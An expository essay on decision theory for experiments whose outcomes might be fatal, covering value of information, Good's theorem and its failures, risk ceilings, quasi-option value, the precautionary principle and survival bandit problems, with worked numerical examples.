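# Choosing which predictions and experiments to pursue when some outcomes threaten survival

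## How the value of an experiment or forecast is calculated, and what a fatal outcome changes

Decision theory weighs the money, time and risk involved in an experiment or forecast against the chance that it will lead to a better decision. The *value of information* is how much better the best decision turns out, on average, if the chooser knows the result before deciding. Statisticians worked out the calculation in the mid-twentieth century for problems such as whether to accept a shipment of parts or adopt a new drug, and health economists now use it to judge new treatments. In such problems, people can safely assume that whoever orders the test will survive to read the result.

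A *fatal outcome* is one after which the learner (a single agent, a population or all of humanity) can no longer act or learn. Some tests raise doubt about whether the learner will survive them, including the first nuclear explosion, experiments that make a virus more contagious, and trials of AI systems with dangerous abilities. A fatal outcome removes the later choice that the information would have improved, so someone who ranks experiments only by what they teach may pick one whose results nobody survives to use. The ordinary calculation of an experiment's value can account for this, but only if it includes the danger of the test itself.

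### Prior, posterior and utility

The calculation uses a list of acts, a list of possible states of the world, a utility for each consequence, and a probability for each state. A *utility* measures how good a consequence is to the chooser. A *prior* is the chooser's probability for a state before seeing a result, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for a state is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of the observed result in that state. The expected utility of an act is its average utility over the states, weighted by their probabilities. Under the standard theory, the best act is the one with the highest expected utility.

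Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, include the choice of experiment in this scheme. They assign a utility u(e, z, a, θ) to performing experiment e, observing result z and choosing act a when the true state is θ. To evaluate an experiment before running it, they work backwards from its possible results. For each result, they find the act with the highest expected utility under the posterior for that result. They then average these highest expected utilities, weighting each by the current probability of its result. They call this preposterior analysis.

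The rest of this section uses an invented example. A technology has a 0.9 probability of being safe. Adopting it is worth 110 if it is safe and 0, a disaster, if it is not. Not adopting it is worth 100 either way.

| Act | Safe (0.9) | Dangerous (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adopt | 110 | 0 | 99 |

Without further information abstaining wins, narrowly. Now suppose someone offers to reveal the truth beforehand. With probability 0.9 the chooser will hear "safe", adopt, and get 110; with probability 0.1 the chooser will hear "dangerous", abstain, and get 100. The average is 109, so perfect information is worth 9. In general:

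```
value of perfect information = E[ max over a of u(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]
```

The first term allows a different act in each state, while the second fixes one act for all states. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* is the other standard source for this quantity, which decision analysts also call the value of clairvoyance.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also break the value down by what the chooser learns. If the chooser learns that the technology is safe, they adopt it instead of abstaining, and gain 10. Learning that it is dangerous is worth nothing, because they would have abstained anyway. The total value of 9 therefore comes entirely from the 0.9 chance of learning that the technology is safe (0.9 × 10).

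Real tests are imperfect, and for them the posterior replaces certainty:

```
value of sample information = E over z [ max over a of E[ u(a, θ) | z ] ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]
```

A harmless test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever state is true, reports "safe" with probability 0.74. The posterior probability of safety is then about 0.97, and adopting is worth about 107. The test reports "dangerous" with probability 0.26. The posterior probability of danger is then about 0.69, and abstaining is better. The average value is 105.2, so the test adds 5.2 to the value of the best choice without it. Subtracting the test's cost gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. They also show that it is never worth spending more on an experiment than the value of perfect information, which is 9 here.

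### Counting bits instead

In another tradition, an experiment's value is how much its result reduces uncertainty on average, whether or not it changes a decision. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Lindley applied Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty from communication theory to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world. Shannon's entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is zero when one state is certain and largest when all states are equally likely. *Expected information gain* is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior.

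For the technology, the prior entropy is 0.469 bits. A perfect test removes all of it. The 80% test removes about 0.105 bits, or 22% of the uncertainty, yet it delivers 58% of the perfect test's value. A test can also reduce uncertainty and have no value. For example, an alarm might never sound for a safe technology and sound for a dangerous one only 5% of the time. Silence would raise the probability of safety from 0.9 to about 0.905, still below the 0.909 above which adopting is the better choice, and a sounding alarm would confirm the plan to abstain. The alarm would remove about 0.017 bits of uncertainty but have no value, because neither result would change the decision.

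Measuring information in bits is still reasonable when a laboratory doesn't know which decisions its results will inform, because assigning a utility to every possible use would be guesswork. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that statisticians usually choose the experiment that maximises some measure of information, leaving aside the experiment's costs, and that they disagree about which measures are valid. Leaving costs aside is harmless when the candidate experiments have similar costs, but it is a serious omission when one of them might kill the experimenter.

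### Good's theorem

The instinct that more information is better has support from a theorem, usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, that a free observation never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces its history. Good proved the theorem in a three-page note in 1967, replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less if both are correct relative to their evidence. L. J. Savage had already proved the result in 1954, and Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Ramsey had reached the result even earlier, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note published sixty years after his death.

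The proof is short enough to do on the example. Multiply each utility by the probability of its state:

| Act | Safe | Dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adopt | 99 | 0 | 99 |

A chooser without information must pick a whole row, and the best row totals 100. A chooser who will learn the state first can pick the better cell in each column, 99 from the first and 10 from the second, for a total of 109. Choosing column by column can never do worse than choosing one row, since the chooser could always pick the cells of the best row. The same argument holds for imperfect tests, with the columns standing for test results instead of states. The two totals are equal only if one act is best whatever the result, as with the feeble alarm.

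Good's note includes the important proviso that the cost is negligible. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow say that a "free" observation must have no cost in money, time or lost opportunity. It also must not affect any event on which the success of a later act depends, although it should affect the learner's beliefs about those events. The learner must also be sure to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.

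Good's theorem can fail in ordinary situations. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first look up the villain for free. Looking spoils the novel, so a reader who wants the suspense should decline. Ahmed and Salow give a stranger case, in which looking doesn't change the payoffs. An unmarked dial points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance tells the viewer the position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the viewer knows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer buys a bet on an even number for 60 cents and loses. The glance favors the wrong answer at every position. Ahmed and Salow concede that philosophers dispute whether perception works this way. They conclude that people should make their acts depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is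 rational only when it is a way of doing so.

Good's proof also assumes that the learner, after seeing the result, can choose from the same acts as before the observation. This assumption is easy to overlook.

Few real tests leave anyone certain of anything, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof of Good's theorem to learners who revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence. Experts asked about a catastrophe may be willing to give only a range of probabilities, so a real committee might not have a single figure like the 0.9 in the example. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find that the theorem does not carry over to such imprecise beliefs under the decision theories they consider plausible, though much depends on how one treats a series of choices.

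### A test that can kill

Suppose now that the only way to learn whether the technology is safe is to try it. The trial reveals the truth, but it kills the learner with probability k if the technology is dangerous and does no harm otherwise. Death counts as 0, as does the disaster of adopting a dangerous technology.

```
value of testing = 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × [ (1 − k) × 100 + k × 0 ] = 99 + 10(1 − k)
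```

At k = 0 the total is 109, the same as with perfect information. Testing is better than abstaining only if the total exceeds 100, which requires k below 0.9. At k = 0.9 the overall chance of death is 9%, since the technology is dangerous only one time in ten. This limit is remarkably permissive, because it lets a 90% chance of moving from 100 to 110 offset a 9% chance of death.

The permissiveness comes from the utility assigned to death. Let death be worth −L instead of 0. A death then costs 100 + L compared with abstaining, and the condition becomes

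```
k < 90 / (100 + L)
```

At L = 900, the limit on k is 9%, or an overall chance of death of 0.9%. Raiffa and Schlaifer's ceiling gives the same limit, because it requires the expected loss from the test, 0.1 × k × (100 + L), to stay below the value of perfect information, which is 9. For any prior at which abstaining is the better choice without a test, the limit on k is the odds that the technology is safe, multiplied by the gain from safe adoption and divided by the loss from death. With odds of 9 to 1, a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the limit is 90%. If the probability of safety falls from 90% to 80%, the odds fall to 4 to 1 and the limit falls to 40%, so people who disagree modestly about the prior can reach opposite conclusions about whether to run the test.

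L cannot be derived from the mathematics. For a firm, one could estimate it by asking what risk of bankruptcy the owners would accept in exchange for possible gains. For humanity, it depends on how much weight one gives to future people. Some writers reject any finite trade-off, which leads to rival rules for fatal outcomes.

In the extreme case where k = 1, the test always kills if the technology is dangerous. Survival therefore means the technology is safe and death means it is dangerous, so the test provides the full 0.469 bits. With death again worth 0, the test's value is 99, one less than abstaining. It has the same payoffs as adopting the technology without testing, 110 if safe and 0 if dangerous. The harmless 80% test provides less than a quarter as many bits, but its value is 6.2 higher.

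Finding that the technology is safe contributes 0.137 of the 0.469 bits, and finding that it is dangerous contributes 0.332, because rare results are more informative. So at k = 1, about 70% of the information gain comes from the outcome that no learner survives. The information gain is the same for every k, since each outcome identifies the state whether or not anyone lives to know it.

Raising k does reduce the chance of a *warning result*, meaning one that reveals a danger while there is still time to act on it. The trial produces one with probability 0.1 × (1 − k). At k = 1 this probability is zero because every bad result is fatal, so everyone who lived through such trials would remember only good results.

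In Good's table, the proof fails because of a single cell. The proof takes the better entry from the "dangerous" column, which is the 10 for abstaining. After a fatal test that entry is 0, because a dead learner cannot abstain. The sum of the maxima drops from 109 to 99, and the inequality no longer holds. Ahmed and Salow's advice leads to the same conclusion, since the learner's act does not depend on the answer when the learner is alive to act after only one of the two answers.

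The fatal test can be reconciled, at least arithmetically, with the principle that free information cannot hurt. Wheeler reports that Bayesians usually reply to supposed exceptions by saying that they hide a loss caused by learning, and that once this loss is counted, the problem is an ordinary trade-off. For the fatal test, crediting the full 9 and subtracting 100 + L for each death gives the right answer.

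Raiffa and Schlaifer's formulas for the value of information, however, assume that utility is the sum of two parts, one for the experiment and one for the later act. They defend this with the example of a clinic director who measures the harm of a drug trial by the patients not cured during it and the benefit by the patients cured afterward. Adding is reasonable there because the clinic survives to use the result, even if the trial harms the people in it. If the learner dies, no later act makes any difference, and a sum in which the later act makes the same difference whatever happened in the experiment cannot represent that. The charge of 100 + L corrects for this by crediting the dead learner with the value of abstaining and then subtracting it. The correction works only if the charge covers everything the learner would have gone on to do. A budget that counted only equipment, staff time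 and compensation would miss most of that. It is safer to return to the general utility u(e, z, a, θ), unsplit, and include the value of death in every history in which the learner dies.

### Studying a fatal event without causing it

"Dangerous research" can mean research on a dangerous subject or research that is itself dangerous. A survey of the sky is only the first kind. It changes what astronomers believe about an asteroid but not the asteroid's orbit, so it meets Ahmed and Salow's condition that observing must not affect the events in question. Good's theorem applies in full to such a study, apart from the study's cost, however terrible the event. In the example, a harmless study of the dangerous technology is worth up to 9, while a trial of it with k = 1 is worth −1, even though both give the same information about the same hazard.

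The same calculation works if we replace the technology with an event that nobody chooses, such as an earthquake or an epidemic. "Abstain" then means paying for protection, and "adopt" means doing nothing.

A worse disaster makes a study more valuable only if the chooser would otherwise go ahead. In the example, the chooser already abstains by default, so a harmless study is worth 9 whether the disaster is worth 0 or −900. All of that value comes from the chance of learning that the technology is safe to adopt. Now suppose the technology is safe with probability 0.95. Adopting it untested is worth 104.5 and abstaining is worth 100, so the chooser adopts by default. A harmless study is then worth 5, all of it from the 5% chance of a warning that leads the chooser to abstain and get 100 instead of 0. If the disaster is worth −L, the study is worth 0.05 × (100 + L), which grows with L until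 L = 90. Beyond that point the chooser abstains by default, and the study's value stays at 9.5.

The study's value also depends on timing. If the warning has only a 50% chance of arriving before the technology is in use, then with L = 0 the study is worth 2.5 instead of 5. Information measures for forecasting questions don't account for this, because an accurate forecast scores the same number of bits whether it is early or late.

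The value of a potentially fatal test also depends on what people would do without it. With a 0.95 chance of safety and death worth 0, testing is worth 104.5 + 5(1 − k), which is never less than the 104.5 from adopting untested. Even a test that is certain to kill when the technology is dangerous does no harm relative to adopting untested, which would have killed in the same cases. People who intend to go ahead regardless can therefore find almost any trial worthwhile, while people who would otherwise abstain can find the same trial reckless, even if both groups agree on its probabilities of harm. The comparison is valid only if the claim about what would happen without the test is correct. The formulas take that claim as given, and someone who wants the trial has a motive to say that adoption is coming anyway.

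## Rules for weighing learning against a chance of ending everything

In an invented example, a laboratory can run one of three studies. A desk study has a learning value of 2 and no fatal risk, a small test has a learning value of 6 and a 0.1% chance of a fatal outcome, and a full test has a learning value of 9 and a 1% chance of a fatal outcome. These learning values are averages that already count the lesson as worthless if nobody survives to use it. K is the value of everything else that a fatal outcome would destroy. People who accept all these figures can still disagree about which study to run, because they may follow any of five rules.

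### A finite price on a fatal outcome

Someone who maximises expected utility multiplies K by each study's chance of a fatal outcome and subtracts the product from its learning value.

| Study | Learning value | Fatal risk | Net value, K = 100 | Net value, K = 1,000 | Net value, K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk study | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Small test | 6 | 0.1% | 5.9 | 5 | −4 |
| Full test | 9 | 1% | 8 | −1 | −91 |

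Moving from the small test to the full test adds 3 to the learning value and 0.9 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile only if K is below 3/0.009, or about 333. Moving from the desk study to the small test adds 4 to the learning value and 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile only if K is below 4,000. The full test is therefore best when K is below about 333, the small test when K is between 333 and 4,000, and the desk study when K is above 4,000.

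People who disagree about K may still agree on its range. If one unit of learning value is worth as much as 10 million lives, the eight billion people now alive are worth 800 units, and the small test is best. If one unit is worth a thousand lives, they are worth 8 million units, and the desk study is best by a wide margin.

When K is this high, the choice depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. If K is 8 million, a fatal risk of one in a million means an expected loss of 8 units, which rules out the small test. At a risk of one in ten million, the expected loss is 0.8 units and the small test still ranks first. The laboratory would have to tell these two risks apart before deciding.

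### An infinite price

Some people refuse to put a finite figure on K, the loss if humanity ends. If K is infinite, any fatal risk above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so only the desk study is acceptable, provided it carries no fatal risk. But an asteroid or an epidemic could end humanity whichever option the laboratory chooses. Every option then has an infinite expected loss, and the calculation no longer ranks a 0.1% risk above a 1% risk.

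One repair is to rank the options by their total chance of a fatal outcome and use learning value only to break ties. Ties are rare, so learning value would almost never count. A laboratory following this rule would give up a cure for cancer to avoid an extra fatal risk of one in a trillion. It would also run the full test whenever the lesson would cut some other fatal risk by more than the test adds, so the rule isn't reliably cautious either.

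### A ceiling on the risk

A *risk ceiling* is a maximum allowed probability of a fatal outcome. The laboratory learns as much as it can without exceeding it. A ceiling of 0.5% excludes the full test, so the laboratory runs the small one. A ceiling is easier to write into a regulation because nobody has to choose a value for K. But it excludes any test above the limit, however much that test would teach. A test with a learning value of 500 and a risk of 0.6% would be excluded, although its net value at K = 1,000 is 494.

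A ceiling must also cover a whole programme of tests. If a laboratory runs 1,000 independent tests at 0.1% each, every one of them passes, and the chance of at least one fatal outcome is

```
1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63
```

Under a 0.5% ceiling for the whole programme, the laboratory could run five such tests but not six. To run all 1,000, it would have to cut the risk of each to about 0.0005%. A ceiling on single tests also gives people a reason to divide up their work. The laboratory could split the full test into ten permissible stages at 0.1% each and end up with the same 1% risk. Risk also accumulates across institutions. Ten laboratories that each use a 0.5% allowance create a combined risk of 4.9%.

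The figure of 63% assumes that the risk of each test is independent. The danger might instead depend on a single unknown fact. For example, there might be a 0.1% chance that the process is always fatal, and otherwise it is always safe. The first test would then reveal which is true, and the next 999 would add no risk. Anyone setting a ceiling for a programme therefore needs to judge how the risks of its tests are connected.

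The laboratory could also exploit a ceiling by drawing lots, running the full test with probability 4/9 and the small test with probability 5/9. Its fatal risk would be exactly the 0.5% allowed, and its average learning value would be 7.3, compared with 6 from the small test alone. Few people would want a laboratory to reach its risk limit by lottery. A regulator can prevent this by applying the ceiling to whichever test the laboratory runs.

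All of this assumes the risk of each test is known. Suppose nine of ten advisers put the small test's risk at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 5%. The average is 0.59%, so one adviser's estimate is enough to put the test over the ceiling. Someone who distrusts such averages may prefer to plan for the worst case.

### The worst case

The simplest form of worst-case reasoning picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of the desk study is 2, and the worst outcome of either test is the loss of K, so the rule picks the desk study. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would pick the desk study even if the tests had a fatal risk of one in a billion. Like the infinite price, it gives no guidance once the desk study could also end in catastrophe.

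A milder version suits people who can give only a range of probabilities. They calculate each option's expected utility at the least favourable probability in the range, then choose the option with the highest result. If K is 1,000 and the small test's risk is between 0.05% and 0.3%, the test is worth at least 3, so they choose it over the desk study. If the range extends to 0.5%, the test may be worth only 1, so they choose the desk study.

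### When free information does harm

Good's theorem fails under this milder rule, so a free observation can leave the laboratory worse off. Let K be 3,000, and suppose everyone agrees that the small test's risk is 0.1%. The test is then worth 3 and the desk study 2, so the laboratory plans to run the test. A technician offers a free check for an impurity. Half of all samples contain it, but nobody knows what share of the fatal samples do. It could be all of them or none.

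Whether or not the check finds the impurity, the risk for this sample could be anything from 0 to 0.2%. At 0.2% the test is worth 0, so the laboratory switches to the desk study and ends up with 2 instead of 3. It would give up as much as 1 unit to avoid the check, even though the check is free.

The trouble comes from combining two fears that cannot both be justified. If the laboratory finds the impurity, it worries that the impurity marks the fatal samples, and if it finds none, it worries that the absence of the impurity marks them. Bradley and Steele found this kind of failure for imprecise beliefs.

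Precise probabilities do not always prevent the problem. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted utility* for people who dislike risk more than expected utility allows. Under this theory, the chooser starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, a small chance of death counts almost double. For the three studies, K would then have to be below roughly 165 for the full test and below about 2,000 for the small one.

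Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives an example in which such a chooser refuses free evidence. There are two lotteries and three possible states:

| | State 1 (1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Before choosing, the chooser can find out for free whether state 3 holds.

```
Without looking:
  first lottery   =  0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)²  ≈ 0.28
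  second lottery  = −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)²  ≈ 0.14

After learning that state 3 does not hold:
  first lottery   =  1 + 1 × (1/3)²  ≈ 1.11
  second lottery  = −1 + 5 × (2/3)²  ≈ 1.22
```

Without looking, the chooser takes the first lottery, but after looking and ruling out state 3, the chooser switches to the second. Ruling out state 3 doubles the chance of winning 4, from 1/3 to 2/3, and squaring the chance makes its weight four times as large. If state 3 holds, both lotteries pay nothing, so looking first amounts to taking the second lottery. That lottery is worth only 0.14 by the chooser's present standards, so the chooser would rather not look.

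According to Ye, some philosophers consider such refusals a serious objection to these theories, while others conclude that free evidence is sometimes bad. Ye argues that more evidence always helps people who are certain to follow whichever plan looked best at the start. Evidence only adds to the plans available, since one can always plan to ignore it. The laboratory could decide to run the small test whatever the impurity check finds, and the lottery player could look and take the first lottery anyway. A committee could bind itself by writing down its decision rule before the results come in, though its members would then have to follow a plan that seems wrong to them when they carry it out.

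This remedy does not cover fatal tests. Ye's principle applies only when collecting the evidence does not change the value of later outcomes, and a fatal test can prevent those outcomes altogether.

### The value of waiting

The fifth rule comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step if better information is expected later. The usual example is a wilderness that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and more can be learned by waiting.

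The three studies illustrate this rule. If K is 300, the full test is worth 6 today and is the best choice. Suppose all the danger comes from a design flaw that has a 10% chance of being present. With the flaw, the full test has a 10% chance of being fatal and the small test a 1% chance. An analysis due in a year will reveal whether the flaw exists. If it doesn't, the full test is worth 9. If it does, the full test is worth −21 and the small test 3, so the laboratory would run the small test instead. Waiting is therefore worth 8.4 on average, before counting any loss from the delay, which is 2.4 more than running the full test today. The laboratory should wait unless the year's delay reduces the value by more than 2.4. There is a 90% chance that it will then run the full test, so this rule is much less restrictive than a ban.

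In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) worked out when the prospect of learning should make a first decision more cautious. In this model, information arrives over time, whatever the chooser does. That assumption matters for dangerous experiments because if only the full test could reveal the flaw, a year of waiting would teach the laboratory nothing and so would have no quasi-option value.

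In Epstein's simplest case, one step fixes every later decision. Someone who has taken it cannot use new information, so better information raises only the value of holding back. If holding back is the best choice when little information is coming, it is therefore still the best choice when more is coming, whatever the utility function. The wilderness example fits this case if the choice is all or nothing.

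Most decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much land to build on. For these, Epstein looks at the best expected utility available later, J(x, π), given the first choice x and the posterior π. The result depends on how the benefit of a little more x varies with π:

```
∂J/∂x convex in π    →  better information raises the best x
∂J/∂x concave in π   →  better information lowers the best x
∂J/∂x neither        →  the effect can go either way
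```

Better information spreads the possible posteriors further apart. This raises the average of a convex function of the posterior, so a little more x becomes more attractive.

Epstein applied the condition to a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not highways back into farmland. The prospect of better information leads the planner to pave less now, as intuition suggests, but only if some results would lead the planner to pave more later and others would not.

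In Epstein's savings example, expecting to learn more can lead a person to save less, even though spending is irreversible. The person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and will learn something about the return on savings before the second decision. Saving more keeps options open, but better information also improves the person's prospects, which reduces the need to save. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike gambles over a given share of their wealth. People save more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and at exactly 1 the two effects cancel.

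Epstein also considers a firm that must order machinery before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers after receiving news about the price. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of more informative news leads the firm to order less machinery. If they cannot, it orders more, because machinery makes hiring more profitable when the news is good. The prospect of learning can therefore favour a larger commitment if that commitment makes the later information more useful.

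Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage that scientists will later understand better. For small risks, people should consume less now in anticipation of this knowledge if their prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. *Prudence* measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone save. When relative risk aversion is a constant α and consumption is c, prudence is (α + 1)/c and risk aversion is α/c, so the condition reduces to α < 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's savings example.

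Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the case for waiting holds much more widely. They note that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, so a case that fails it may still favour waiting. They also measure caution by how close the first choice comes to the one that leaves the most room for later decisions, and by that measure Epstein's firm is not an exception. They accept two exceptions but consider them unusual and probably unimportant in practice. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* also finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails for people who are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings example, these are the highly risk-averse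 people, who save less when they expect to learn more. Gollier and Treich are more doubtful, saying that the advice to preserve flexibility has a weak economic basis because other effects can outweigh it.

A single act that could end everything resembles Epstein's simplest case, which requires no condition on utility. The exceptions matter more for dangers that build up gradually. For example, people who expect science to improve may rationally pollute more today because they expect to handle the consequences better later.

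### Paying for a yes-or-no answer

The laboratory's year of waiting was worthwhile because the analysis answered one question correctly. *On the Value of the Tail Event Information* (Bakır, 2025) calculates how much a risk-averse investor would pay to learn whether an investment's return will exceed a critical threshold. This *buying price* is the payment that leaves the investor exactly as well off with the information as without it.

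Knowing whether an outcome will exceed one well-chosen threshold can be worth as much as having far more detailed information. In one of Bakır's examples, an investor can ask whether a return will exceed each of three thresholds. The most useful answer alone is worth about $454,000, the same as all three together. For an investor who would otherwise do nothing, the most useful threshold is the break-even point, and the answer is worth less as the threshold moves away from it in either direction. Knowing whether a loss will be enormous is therefore worth less to this investor than knowing whether there will be a loss at all, since any loss is reason enough to stay out.

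In another example, a gas company plans to drill the first of its two fields, whose yield is fairly predictable. The second could turn out much better or much worse. Information about the second field is worth up to almost $30 million, about ten times as much as information about the first, because it is more likely to change the company's plan. It becomes worthless if its accuracy falls to slightly less than 80%, because even good news would then not persuade the company to switch. When Bakır let the accuracy vary with the threshold, it had to reach about 90% before the company would pay anything for the information.

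These prices do not apply directly to fatal outcomes. The gas company has $100 billion in assets and is considering profits of at most $1 billion, so none of the outcomes could ruin it. Bakır leaves the value of information about extreme events to future research.

### The precautionary principle and Wildavsky's reply

The precautionary principle appears in several treaties and national laws. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies it to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, take it to mean that people should not delay preventive measures because they expect science to progress. This is compatible with the case for waiting, since both are reasons to keep options open. People should postpone the risky step until they know more, but protect against it without delay.

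The principle is most convincing when it applies only to fatal outcomes. An authority that wrongly forbids a safe test loses time but can permit it later, but it can never correct the mistake of permitting a fatal one. The people who propose a test also tend to benefit from it and to supply the estimates of its risk, and the first clear sign that they were wrong might be the catastrophe itself. So if there is a credible mechanism by which a test could end everything, its proposers should have to show that this will not happen. They can use *proxy experiments*, which are safer tests that answer part of the same question. This version of the principle doesn't require an infinite K or proof of zero risk, but it does require a credible mechanism, because otherwise an authority could forbid almost anything.

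Gollier and Treich warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can use the precautionary principle as a cover for protectionism. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected more fundamentally in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that forbidding trials until they are shown to be safe leaves existing dangers in place. For example, people keep dying of a disease while regulators hold back a drug that might have cured it. Much of what people know about safety also came from trials that nobody could have guaranteed to be safe in advance.

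Wildavsky's point applies even if one cares only about avoiding a fatal outcome. Suppose a natural hazard has a 2% chance of ending everything over the next century, and the lesson from the small test would halve that chance. Running the test would lower the total risk to about 1.1%, including the risk from the test itself, so banning it to prevent a fatal outcome would nearly double the chance of one.

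The argument is weaker if the existing danger is terrible but would not end everything. A disease that kills a million people a year leaves others alive to look for a cure, while a test that ends everything does not. The argument is also weaker if a safer desk study could provide the same knowledge more slowly. The natural hazard is about 0.02% a year, and the knowledge would reduce it to 0.01%. If the desk study took three years longer than the small test, the delay would add 0.03% to the total risk, against 0.1% for the test. The small test would be safer only if the desk study took over ten years longer.

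## Learning agents that can go broke or destroy themselves

Unlike a laboratory that runs a single study, gamblers, investors and trading programs choose repeatedly, and each result changes what they know and what they can afford to try next. Statisticians call this kind of choice a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. A player repeatedly picks one of several options without knowing how well each pays, and has to divide the plays between trying options out and using the one that looks best. The player can always afford another play in the usual version, but in the survival version play ends for good when the player's budget reaches zero.

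### How often a good bet ruins the player

An option wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise, so it gains 0.2 per play on average. A player with 3 units uses it indefinitely. Let r be the chance that the budget ever falls one unit below its present level. With probability 0.4 this happens on the first play. With probability 0.6 the player wins first, and the budget must then fall by one unit twice, which has a chance of r². So

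```
r = 0.4 + 0.6 r²
```

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The right one is 2/3, because the budget tends to grow and a fall is not certain. Losing a budget of B units takes B such falls in a row:

```
chance of ruin = (0.4 / 0.6)^B
```

For 3 units this is about 30%, and for 10 units about 1.7%. With 3 units, almost four-fifths of the ruins happen within the first 20 plays, when the player has had little time to learn. In an ordinary bandit problem, the early plays are the best time to experiment because the player can make up any losses later.

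Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out how well a player can do when the odds are unknown. One of their examples is a drug trial that stops if the patients' combined results become too poor. For most of their analysis, each play pays −1, 0 or 1. An option's chance of ruining a player who uses nothing else is then the probability of losing divided by the probability of winning, raised to the power B, or 1 if losing is at least as likely as winning. They ran simulations with these three options and a budget of 9:

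| Option | Loses 1 | Pays 0 | Wins 1 | Average payoff | Chance of ruin if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 13% |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Third | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 100% |

The first option pays best, but the second is much safer. A player who knew the odds could use the second until the budget reached 50, which takes about 800 rounds on average, and then switch to the first. This would give almost the full earnings of the first option, with about a 0.2% chance of ruin.

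### Learning on a small budget

Players who don't know the odds have to find the safe option while they are still poor. Riou and colleagues prove that no strategy is best for every set of options. In an ordinary bandit problem, a good strategy's *regret*, its shortfall from always using the best option, becomes a negligible share of total earnings. In the survival version, a player whose chance of ruin rises by one percentage point loses, on average, about 1% of what they would have earned, however long the game. Riou and colleagues therefore look for *Pareto-optimal* strategies, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well on every set of options and better on some.

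Their main theorem on ruin starts from a division of the budget among the options. In the simulation, each of the three options gets 3 units. The chances that each option would lose its own share are 0.8³, 0.5³ and 1, and their product is 6.4%. Any strategy with a chance of ruin below this product on one set of options must have a chance above the corresponding product on some other set. A player can match the product by using the options in any order and dropping each one once it has lost its share, because ruin then requires every option to fail separately. A player who knows the odds has a 0.2% chance of ruin, so most of the 6.4% comes from not knowing them.

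Separate budgets protect the player but can make it abandon a good option. In the long run, the first option has a 51% chance of losing its 3 units, and the player would then never try it again. Riou and colleagues solve this by having the player restart once the budget passes a set level, 810 units in the main simulation. The player treats what it has as a new starting budget and divides it again, so an option that was too risky with 9 units gets another trial. This strategy requires the player to know the total number of rounds, T, in advance. Riou and colleagues prove that it is Pareto-optimal if the level is chosen correctly for T, and conjecture that no strategy can be Pareto-optimal unless the player knows T.

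To compare strategies in the simulation, they define *survival regret*:

```
survival regret = (1 − p) × m × T − expected total reward
```

Here p is the chance of ruin with equal separate budgets, and m is the highest average payoff of any option. The benchmark is an imaginary player who avoids ruin as often as the separate budgets allow and always uses the best-paying option. Over 20,000 rounds, this player earns 0.936 × 0.1 × 20,000, or 1,872.

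They ran each strategy 200 times. Two of the strategies are standard and ignore ruin. *UCB* (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the average payoff of options the player has tried less often. *Thompson sampling* draws a guess about the odds at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

| Strategy | Share of runs ending in ruin |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30% |
| UCB | 10% |
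| Separate budgets | 5.5% |
| Separate budgets, restarting at 81 units | 8% |
| Separate budgets, restarting at 810 units | 4.5% |
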